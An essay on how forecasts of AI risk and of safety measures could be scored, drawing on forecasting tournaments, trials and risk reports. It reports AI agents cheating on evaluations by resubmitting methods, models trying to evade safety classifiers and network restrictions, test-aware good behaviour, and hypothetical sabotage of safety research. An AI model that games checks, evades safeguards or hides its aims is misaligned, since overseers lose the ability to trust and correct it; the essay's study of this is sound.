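If these four events were independent, they would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, and a forecaster who misjudged that would probably miss all of them. Counted as one event, they favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

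The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, but there it made their forecasts less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

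Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, but not that it beat the trend algorithm.

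This is a problem for anyone who wants to choose an authority by track record. The no-change rule would give extinction a probability of zero, and nobody thinks its good score is a reason to accept that estimate.

### What a correlation would have shown

The institute compared the accuracy of participants' short-run forecasts, up to 2025, with their estimates of various long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

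Whether accuracy carries over depends on r, the correlation between accuracy on one subject and accuracy on another. We can't calculate it here because opinions about 2100 can't be scored for accuracy yet. If the accurate forecasters had been much less worried than the others, many people would have taken this as support for 0.38% over 3%, but it would only have been a correlation between accuracy and an opinion.

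The accurate forecasters might have been less worried because they had better judgment, or because they habitually gave low probabilities, which scores well whenever little happens. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks, so such general habits probably do affect people's answers.

One forecaster might give every event a 5% chance and another might give every event 15%, with neither knowing anything about the events. After twenty questions, their average Brier scores would depend only on how many of the events happened.

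| Events that happened, out of 20 | Always says 5% | Always says 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| 2 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.128 |

If forecasters answered a question about extinction in the same way, the less worried ones would be more accurate in a quiet period and the more worried ones in a busy period. The 38 questions covered both dramatic events that did not happen and AI progress that few people expected. Their effects may have partly cancelled out, in which case a different set of questions could produce a correlation in either direction.

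The near-zero result is also less firm than it looks. Even if all 169 participants had answered every question and there were no real link, chance would often produce correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction. Noise also hides real links. Suppose that luck accounts for half the variation in people's accuracy scores, and that accidents of wording and mood account for half the variation in their risk estimates. A true correlation of 0.3 would then show up as

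0.3 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.15

and would be hard to tell from nothing.

Both the accuracy scores and the risk estimates appear to be considerably noisy. The scores rest on only thirty-eight questions, and the outcomes of some, like those on AI benchmarks, rose and fell together. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* says that participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk, and people who give similar answers get similar scores. In a survey of the public, the Forecasting Research Institute found that asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. In the discussion under the institute's announcement, an employee said that this probably affected the tournament's participants less, but added that forecasting low probabilities is "very little studied".

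The tournament is decent evidence against a strong link between short-run accuracy and views on risk, but it provides little evidence about whether a moderate one exists. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly concludes that short-run accuracy is so far limited evidence about whose long-term views are most credible.

Trusting forecasters with good records also leads to different estimates of AI risk depending on whose records we use. In the same discussion, one reader listed forecasters whom the blogger Scott Alexander had singled out for strong results in his annual contests. They included the forecasting group Samotsvety, the combined forecast on Metaculus and possibly Peter Wildeford, and all three put AI risk higher than the average superforecaster does. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that these forecasters may share a community's views.

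### Twenty-five years later

Before 2023, there was hardly any evidence on whether forecasting skill holds up on questions decades out. Muehlhauser looked for old forecasts to grade because he wanted to know how far a grantmaker could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. Many were too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and he asks whether a machine that could only pass IQ tests would count. Most gave no probabilities. Few came with a simple baseline for judging how hard the questions had been, and forecasters often had little reason to try to be accurate, since nobody planned to check. He concluded that we can learn little from the old exercises about whether long-range forecasting works.

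The best evidence since then comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

On nuclear weapons, specialists in the subject did better than other well-informed forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. When specialists gave an event more than a 50% chance, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they weren't just raising the alarm more often. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could be due to chance. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear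 weapons.

Forecasting skill can therefore last for 25 years. But it was specific to one subject, and nobody could have known which one without scoring the forecasts. Both the nuclear and the border specialists had written about their fields, but this didn't help the border specialists forecast.

The samples were also small, with 34 forecasters in 1997, 13 in 1988, and only three countries that changed their nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters some chance of being right, and say that any predictability they found came from asking easy questions in a calm period.

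In 1997, forecasters also answered a question much more like the one about AI. They estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat over the next 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Their average answers are below.

| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in nuclear proliferation | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Other forecasters | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

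No nuclear war had happened by 2022, so the specialists have the better scores. Tetlock and colleagues find that it makes no difference whether we trust them about the rest of the century, because the two groups' forecasts for 50 and 100 years are almost the same.

The numbers contain a further surprise. If we treat each group's averages as one person's forecast, we can work out the chance it gave to a nuclear war between 2022 and 2047, assuming none came earlier:

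- specialists: (29 − 11) / (100 − 11) = 20%
- others: (30 − 18) / (100 − 18) = 15%

The group that scored well because it was less worried about the first 25 years was more worried about the next 25. I would not make much of the gap, because there were only eleven specialists and the scale forced everyone to answer in steps of ten percentage points, but it does run against the assumption that better forecasters are less worried.

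The ranking is also fragile, because a single event could have reversed it, even with 25 years of forecasts about the worst outcome. Tetlock and colleagues calculated what the scores would have been if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists would have done worse than the others, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73.

### Records from the last two years

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, which describes how AI might advance from unreliable assistants in 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In early 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025 and reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the quantities it had predicted were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of its descriptive predictions were on schedule.

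In the scenario, the best AI system scored 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The actual figure was 74.5%. The scenario's leading company earned $18 billion a year, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged over categories to keep these from dominating. The plain average of all fifteen would have been 75%, and the median was 84%.

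One of the lowest marks was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of the starting point, the speed-up in early 2025.

The group learned from this unusually honest exercise that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, with some allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff, the rapid takeoff that the scenario put in 2027 would come between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But the exercise did not score a probability. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's co-authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that working out a specific possibility in detail can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely. Someone who gave the scenario a 5% chance and someone who gave it 50% would both get the same grade of 65%.

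Other forecasters made probabilistic predictions for 2025, some too high and some too low. Respondents to one survey expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But it points out that someone who expects human-level AI to come late because she thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it might still predict the benchmarks well.

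The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a new panel that will survey AI experts, superforecasters and the public for three years. The discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that it has already had to correct its first report of one question, which asked panelists to predict the panel's own later verdict. Results on a set of very hard programming problems have since exceeded the panel's forecast. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

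Forecasters underestimated benchmark results in 2022, overestimated at least one in 2025, and then underestimated them again. If we had picked a forecaster to trust after any of these rounds, we might have picked one who did badly in the next.

### What the scores were about

Even if these records had been much clearer and one group had won every round, they would still be records of forecasting what AI can do and what will happen in the world. A reader on the forum LessWrong made this point under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, saying that the AI 2027 group could grade benchmarks and revenue rigorously, but that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong.

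That is slightly too strong, because AI 2027 did include one checkable prediction about bad behaviour. It said that AI systems in real use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as when Google's Gemini told a user to die. The graders couldn't decide whether the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" was a counterexample, since users had partly provoked it. Even a clear answer about one chatbot's behaviour would not have shown whether any safety method reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

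Of the results the institute describes from the 2022 tournament, the closest to a forecast about a remedy is on machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air. In 2024 they captured 0.01 million tonnes. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million, too high by factors of 32 and 60. If the machines are D, this is a forecast of whether D arrives on a useful scale, and the experts were the most overoptimistic. One technology is too few to generalize from, but the result gives some reason to be careful when experts in a remedy say how soon it will be ready. It isn't evidence about how much the remedy would help once it existed.

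A low estimate of extinction risk by 2100 is not a claim that AI risk will end, even when the forecaster has an excellent record. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 project put the risk by 2100 at about 0.1%. But when the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of terrible outcomes, they said 30%, compared with 40% for the concerned group, according to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Many of the sceptics apparently thought that the danger would come later, and their 30% would not become negligible even if they predicted the 2020s accurately.

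The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by 1.09 to 1. But A, B and C could all have answered 9% while disagreeing about what D would do, and the result would then not distinguish between them.

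## Predicting the effects of safety measures that can be tested

Most of the forecasts in these records were about what would happen, whereas a forecast about a remedy is about how much difference it will make. People can practise forecasting this too, if they choose a measure that can be tested and a harm that can be counted. For example, they could forecast that "this training method will halve the rate at which the model lies". That claims far less than "this training method will end AI risk", but forecasters will find out if they are badly wrong.

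To score a forecast of a safety measure's effect, somebody has to compare cases with the measure to cases without it. That is easy in a computer game and very hard for a national policy.

### Running the same world twice

After the tournament that produced the superforecasters, IARPA turned to counterfactual forecasts, which are statements about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Intelligence analysts make them whenever they review a failure. They may decide that double-checking their assumptions would have prevented it, and this becomes a rule for the next case. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explained that hardly any research had measured whether such statements were accurate, so there was little evidence that the usual lessons were right. The agency planned to start the FOCUS programme in July 2018, according to Intelligence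 Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA*.

Nobody can rerun history, so IARPA's FOCUS program had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. A researcher can take a simulation back to an earlier date, change one decision, run it again and check a counterfactual forecast against the result. IARPA writes that FOCUS made analysts better at learning from the past, but its public summary contains no scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was or which techniques produced it.

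More recent projects test AI models in the same way, using Freeciv, an open-source game about building empires. In *CivWorldBench* (2026), between three and ten computer-controlled civilizations trade, form alliances and fight for hundreds of turns. The researchers can intervene in the game, and they record things that players can't normally see, such as the civilizations' attitudes. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers freeze a game, give a language model a written report on it, and ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Romans will have more money at turn 180 than at turn 60. The answers get Brier scores. A model can do well by extending past trends, but it does badly if it is too sure that they will continue through a war or a change of regime. According to the paper's subtitle, more capable models make worse forecasts "when it matters most".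 Although this result comes from a game, it should worry anyone who hopes to leave forecasts of AI risk to the best available model.

A forecast about a remedy would be simple to score in such a world. Suppose a forecaster says that an alliance at turn 100 would cut the chance of the Romans being wiped out by turn 200 from 30% to 10%. A researcher runs the game from turn 100 200 times with the alliance and 200 times without it, changing only the random numbers. The Romans are wiped out in 42 runs with the alliance and 54 without it. The alliance has cut the risk by 6 percentage points, give or take about 8, so the forecast of 20 points was much too high.

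The forecasters A, B and C disagree about D, and the same experiment would soon show whose forecast was most accurate. The researcher would survive every catastrophe and so could record it.

The drawback is that Freeciv's designers wrote its rules, so someone who learns how well alliances work in the game has learned what the designers decided. She may also pick up better habits, such as remembering that a change often makes no difference, but only her scores on real questions could show this.

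### A trial that surprised the forecasters

When researchers can't repeat events under different conditions, they can randomly assign people to those conditions instead. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, randomly divided 153 novices into two groups, which spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. One group could use the internet. The other could also use several language models from summer 2025, including some without their usual biological safeguards. The main outcome was the share of each group that completed all three of the most important tasks.

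*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made before the results were in. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |
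| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |

The superforecasters came closest on both success rates, and the virologists were furthest off. The ranking is less clear for the effect of AI, and a forecast about a remedy would also have to predict an effect. The superforecasters were still closest on the difference between the two rates. But on the ratio, the virologists were closer than the superforecasters, despite badly overestimating what novices can do. The virologists expected AI to raise the novices' success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double.

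The trial was small. Its percentages correspond to five people succeeding in one group and four in the other, which is compatible with anything from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 7. The result is good evidence against the typical forecast of a 15-point gain, but weak evidence against a 5-point gain.

A safeguard could be tested in the same kind of trial that Active Site used to test whether AI would help people do something dangerous. A third group could use the same models with all the safeguards switched on, and forecasters could predict how much lower its success rate would be. In mid-2025 the safeguards would have had nothing to prevent, since the group with AI did no better than the group without it. That is B's view of D, which a trial could confirm in this case. With stronger models there may be something to prevent. The trial would need about 200 people in each group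 to have a good chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 20% to 10%.

### Ten faults in small AI models

Experiments on AI models are cheaper, and they allow a better comparison because researchers can copy a model and apply the measure to only one of the copies. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents the job of reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, seeking power and sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For up to 48 hours, they repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw its score on several tests.

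A method's score on a test was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

For all ten failures, the agents' leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then tried a selected method for each failure on a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the gains held.

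They also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising methods. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

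The paper's main text mentions no forecasts of any of this, from the 28 researchers or anyone else, though the experiment could easily have collected them. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which the system then locked so that the agent couldn't change its reasons afterwards. Adding a predicted score to each of these short papers would have produced 1,601 forecasts of a remedy's effect, nearly all of them checkable.

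Scoring forecasts of a safety measure's effect would take only arithmetic. Suppose a model is honest on 40% of a deception test before training and 70% afterwards. The method has closed (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 50%, of the gap to full honesty. A forecaster who predicted 60% has a squared error of 0.01, and one who predicted 10% has a squared error of 0.16. As with the Brier score, forecasters minimize their expected error by reporting what they actually expect.

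The results on larger models would also have been worth forecasting. If the ten results were independent, a forecaster who gave each gain a 90% chance of holding would have beaten one who gave each a 50% chance by 357 to 1. They probably weren't independent, since the same kind of agent devised all the methods. But even if they amounted to only three independent results, the ratio would be nearly 6 to 1. Humanity's survival after D would favour A over C by only 1.25 to 1.

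Forecasters would need to know exactly which result they were predicting. The best of 150 noisy scores will usually fall when the test is repeated, so the fairest question is how a method the researchers have already chosen will score on a new test. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get another chance at a high score.

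Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI model to predict whether a safety method will work before anyone runs the experiment. They want to save computing time, but the model's scores would also show how well the effects of safety methods can be predicted. The scores would cover only failures that already have a test. A forecaster could be excellent at predicting reductions in sycophancy without being able to foresee failures that nobody has thought of yet.

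### Safeguards that governments might adopt

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about a harm much closer to the ones people fear, a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the median expert's estimate of the chance as 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that language models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, also from the institute, reports that the participants estimated how various safeguards would change the risk in 2028.

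Suppose a participant thinks safeguards would reduce the 1.5% to 0.5%. Her answer depends on several forecasts, only some of which can ever be resolved.

| Forecast | Can it resolve? |
|---|---|
| Language models gain the abilities by a given date | Yes, when somebody runs the tests |
| Governments and companies adopt the safeguards | Yes |
| Risk of an epidemic in 2028 under the conditions that come about | Yes, after 2028, with a single yes or no |
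| Risk under the other conditions | No, it is void |
| How much the safeguards reduce the risk | No, because 2028 happens only once |

AI can gain the relevant abilities well before a forecast about an epidemic can be scored. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a virology test on which human experts had averaged 0.22, although beating the average expert is easier than matching a top team.

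We would learn very little from the third row of the table, even though it resolves. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, that will favour an estimate of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by only 1.01 to 1, and it would take almost 250 years without one to reach 20 to 1. An epidemic would favour the higher estimate by 5 to 1, once investigators had agreed that people caused it, but neither outcome would show what effect the safeguards had.

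The laboratory trial can fill part of this gap. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely the same sort of epidemic was in 2028, with a threshold of either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before the trial's results. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing that AI had not measurably helped the novices. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, thirty left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%.

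They also gave the estimates they would make if a later trial found something different. If a quarter of the novices with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it did, their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic would be 0.7%. If half of the novices with AI succeeded, it would be 1.3%. By their estimates, then, a safeguard that kept the success rate at 5% instead of 50% would remove roughly three quarters of the risk. A trial can measure the success rates, but the step from a success rate to the chance of an epidemic is still opinion, which the trial can't correct.

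The forecasters' median prediction for the group with AI was 7% if somebody repeated the trial with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models, and those forecasts could be properly scored.

### What does "very low" mean?

AI companies publish judgments of how dangerous their models are, usually in words. Anthropic releases a document called a system card with each new model. In April 2026, it rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour by Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating was still "very low" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company had raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The system card for its September models repeated the new rating, and Anthropic explained that the incidents had made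 it less certain.

These ratings can't get a Brier score because they contain no numbers. The change from "very low" to "low" could be a doubling or a thousandfold increase. The ratings also have no end date.

Adding a number and a date would not be enough to make Anthropic's rating scorable, because the rating concerns misaligned actions that "irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe". That harm is a change in a probability, which nobody can observe. An AI system that secretly spoiled a piece of safety research in 2026 might cause such a change, and nobody might notice the sabotage for years.

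Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 divides the danger into parts and rates each one. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on LessWrong, explains that the report multiplies the chance that a kind of misalignment exists by the harm it would do and the chance that nobody would stop it in time. For severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere but has escaped notice, the chance that it exists is "very low" and the chance that nobody would stop it in time is "somewhat low". Separate ratings show readers where they disagree with the company, but verbal ratings can't be multiplied until someone assigns them numbers. If "very low" means anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and "somewhat low" anything from 10% to 40%, the product of these two factors alone could range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 250.

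*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier system card, questions whether the tests behind "very low" measure what they are supposed to measure. It argues that the reassurance goes further than the evidence, not that the model is unsafe. If the dispute were about a forecast of something countable, the two sides could at least find out who predicted better.

Anthropic already publishes some of the figures that such a forecast would need. Its monitoring found that Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to get into a service illegitimately. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. "Low" could then become a pair of forecasts like these, with probabilities that are only examples:

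- **A rare, serious incident.** During 2027, a Claude model will enter a real computer system without permission and cause losses of at least $1 million. Three outside investigators, whom Anthropic names before the year starts and who can read its logs, will decide by 30 June 2028. Probability: 3%.
- **A common, minor one.** In the three months after Anthropic releases its next Opus model, its monitoring will find attempts to get around restrictions in at least 0.01% of responses, using the same definition and the same monitoring system as for Opus 5. Probability: 20%.

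The first question is closer to what people worry about, but we would learn slowly from its answers. If "very low" meant 1% and "low" meant 3%, a year without an incident would favour "very low" by only 1.02 to 1. Even if five companies made the same forecast every year for ten years and there were no incidents, the ratio would be only 2.8 to 1. A single incident would favour "low" by 3 to 1.

The second question would resolve several times a year if every company asked it about every model. There would also be plenty of cases to count, since 0.01% of a billion responses is 100,000. But a company could score well on it by knowing its monitoring system well. And both questions would still resolve NO if a model secretly sabotaged safety research and did nothing else wrong.

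### From weaker systems to stronger ones

The main objection to relying on these tests is that they involve systems that people can still correct. A measure may work on all of those systems but fail on one capable enough to resist correction, and people may then have no chance to try again.

One reason to expect such a failure is that a sufficiently capable system could recognize a test and behave well only while it lasted. Anthropic found that Opus 5 showed elevated awareness that it was being tested, though less than some other recent models, and thought this was unlikely to have undermined its conclusions. The August risk report relies heavily on the claim that present models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight. As long as that is true, finding no evidence of hidden misalignment is a reason to think there isn't any, but the same finding would be much weaker evidence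 about a system that was good at hiding.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the true risk will keep rising until something terrible happens. On this view, the lack of disaster so far is only modest evidence of safety. Anthropic partly concedes this in its April report, which described errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not consider these errors a significant danger with Mythos Preview, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

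The reply is that developers can move from today's systems to a superintelligence in small steps. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can test their safety measures on the new one, find any that have weakened, and repair them before going further. The August report uses a version of this argument when it treats the good behaviour of earlier, weaker models as evidence about later ones that Anthropic trained in similar ways.

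Chen and colleagues' results partly support the reply. Besides finding gains on larger models, they had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, the early version's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. But the systems differed little in capability, and people could easily retrain them or switch them off. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

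Small chances of failure add up over many steps. If a safety measure has a 95% chance of still working after each new generation of AI, it has only about a 60% chance of still working after ten. The gradual approach therefore works only if people can notice early failures and recover from them.

The two sides disagree about how a safety measure would fail. If those who trust gradual progress are right, a measure that closes 90% of the gap today might close 85% in the next generation and 75% in the one after, which would give people time to react. Their opponents fear that it will keep closing 90% until a system can gain something by resisting, and then suddenly stop working.

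Forecasts across model generations could test this. Chen and colleagues propose training an AI model on the history of earlier systems to predict which new failures will appear in the next generation. People could make the same kind of forecast about every important safety measure whenever a company prepares a new model. Researchers could also cover several generations at once by developing a measure on a model from 2023 and testing it on one from 2026. Accurate forecasts over jumps that large would be a good reason to trust the gradual approach. It would be a bad sign if measures worked for several generations and then failed without warning, or if more capable models behaved more differently in tests than in real use.

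Suppose people who trust gradual progress give a 95% chance that a measure will perform as forecast in the next generation, and their opponents give 80%. Five successes in a row would favour the first estimate by 2.4 to 1, while a single failure would favour the second by 4 to 1.

But someone could hold a stricter version of the objection and expect every measure to look fine until a system can get away with resisting. She would also give each success a 95% probability, so no number of successes would count against her view. It would gain a lot of support if researchers discovered, in time, a system that had passed every test while hiding its aims.

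## Scoring a judgment against other judgments

Some methods score forecasts without an outcome, so they can be used even when no test can settle a disagreement about a remedy. Most of them reward a forecaster for coming close to other people's judgments, and one only checks whether her own probabilities are consistent with each other.

These methods are attractive for scoring claims about remedies because a panel can give an opinion even on the risk in a world without D. A and B disagree about that risk, so they would get different scores.

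### Predicting the other team

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer she comes to the other team's median forecast. She doesn't know that forecast, but she knows the other team's members are careful people trying to predict other careful people, so her best guide to their answer is usually what she finds by researching the question properly. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

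Other answers can be stable too. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, a forecaster who changed her answer while the others kept theirs would lose the prize. The answers that take less work would no longer win if the forecasters knew that one of them always does the serious modelling. But Karger and colleagues also have to assume that people who do this work expect one another to reach the same answer.

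That assumption is doubtful for AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, sceptics and worried experts still disagreed widely after eight weeks of argument.

Karger and colleagues' mathematical model shows what happens when a forecaster expects others to disagree with her. She loses α times the squared distance between her forecast and the truth, because she cares about being right, and π times the squared distance between her forecast and the others' average, because of the prize. Her best report is

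(α × her own estimate + π × the average she expects) / (α + π)

A forecaster who expects the others to agree with her reports what she believes. But suppose C, who thinks a 20% risk would remain after D, joins a panel that she expects to say 1%. If the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, she will report 2.9%.

Karger and colleagues reply that it makes little sense to expect biased answers from people with excellent records. But C only has to know that the others disagree with her, whether or not she thinks they are biased. Surveys of AI risk have made that disagreement easy to discover.

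Knowledge that few people have creates a similar problem. Someone who has read an obscure article has no reason to use it if the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Fifty outsiders would be much less likely to learn that a company's safety method had failed in an internal test.

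### What the experiments tested

In June 2021, 1,284 paid online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. Karger and colleagues randomly divided them into three groups. The first could win prizes for accuracy, the second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. On a standardized measure of error, where lower is better, the groups' median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. Predicting the panel therefore worked about as well as predicting the outcome, though it worked slightly worse on a second measure that used each person's whole range of estimates.

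Lehmann points out that this differs slightly from the method Karger and colleagues propose. Their participants were predicting the forecasts of people they had reason to think were better forecasters, and those people could win prizes for predicting real outcomes. A panel on AI risk would have no outcome to aim at.

Lehmann also describes a 2025 study by Pavel Atanasov and others that scored people's forecasts of unlikely events against a combination of other forecasts. This method improved people's accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. The result is encouraging because a claim that a remedy works is also a claim about a small probability.

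Karger and colleagues then tried the method on a question with no observable answer. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records estimated how many Americans would die of Covid that year, and how many would die under each of eleven policies and two combinations. The forecasters had to assume that the government adopted each policy immediately and that everything else stayed the same. They were therefore forecasting the effect of causing D, which ordinary conditional forecasts mix with the effects of the circumstances in which people adopt it.

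The teams worked separately for two weeks and ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Their combined forecasts suggested that a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would together save over 40,000 lives that year. A $20 billion vaccine prize ranked last. Later research by others also found that banning large gatherings had a fairly small effect, but it gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked first among single policies.

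In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

The forecasts without new policies could be compared with what happened.

| | Median forecast | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 280,000 | just under 379,000 |
| 2021 | 110,212 | just under 317,000 by 29 September |

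The error for 2020 was more than twice the largest effect that the forecasters expected from any policy. This doesn't refute their ranking, since someone can underestimate an epidemic and still know which measures would slow it. The forecasters had also given a 5% chance of more than 450,000 deaths. But the agreement between the teams didn't prevent them from sharing a large error.

In their 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues suggest using the same method to judge remedies. Two teams would each estimate how much a policy would reduce the risk if governments adopted it at once, and predict the other team's estimate. Karger and colleagues admit that agreement would be "no guarantee of truth". They think this problem is worse for remedies than for explanations of ordinary forecasts, which later events can test.

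The scores for forecasts of D's effect would depend heavily on who joined the panel. If most of the other team agreed with B that D does nothing, A could win the prize only by predicting an effect of about zero. If most of them agreed with A, B would have to predict a reduction of about 20 percentage points to win.

### Good at guessing, and less worried

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. A worried participant could therefore report a high risk and still predict a low median for everyone else. But she was scored on her prediction of other people, which did little to reward care in her own forecast.

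The participants who best predicted others' judgments tended to be less worried. Hadshar gives these median forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100.

| | Everyone in the group | The top fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| Experts on AI | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who are good at predicting others are also good at predicting the world, this is a reason to prefer the lower figures. Hadshar says there is evidence of such a link for short-range questions but not for long-range ones. Only five experts were in the top fifth. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting superforecasters but no better at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have just known their friends' opinions.

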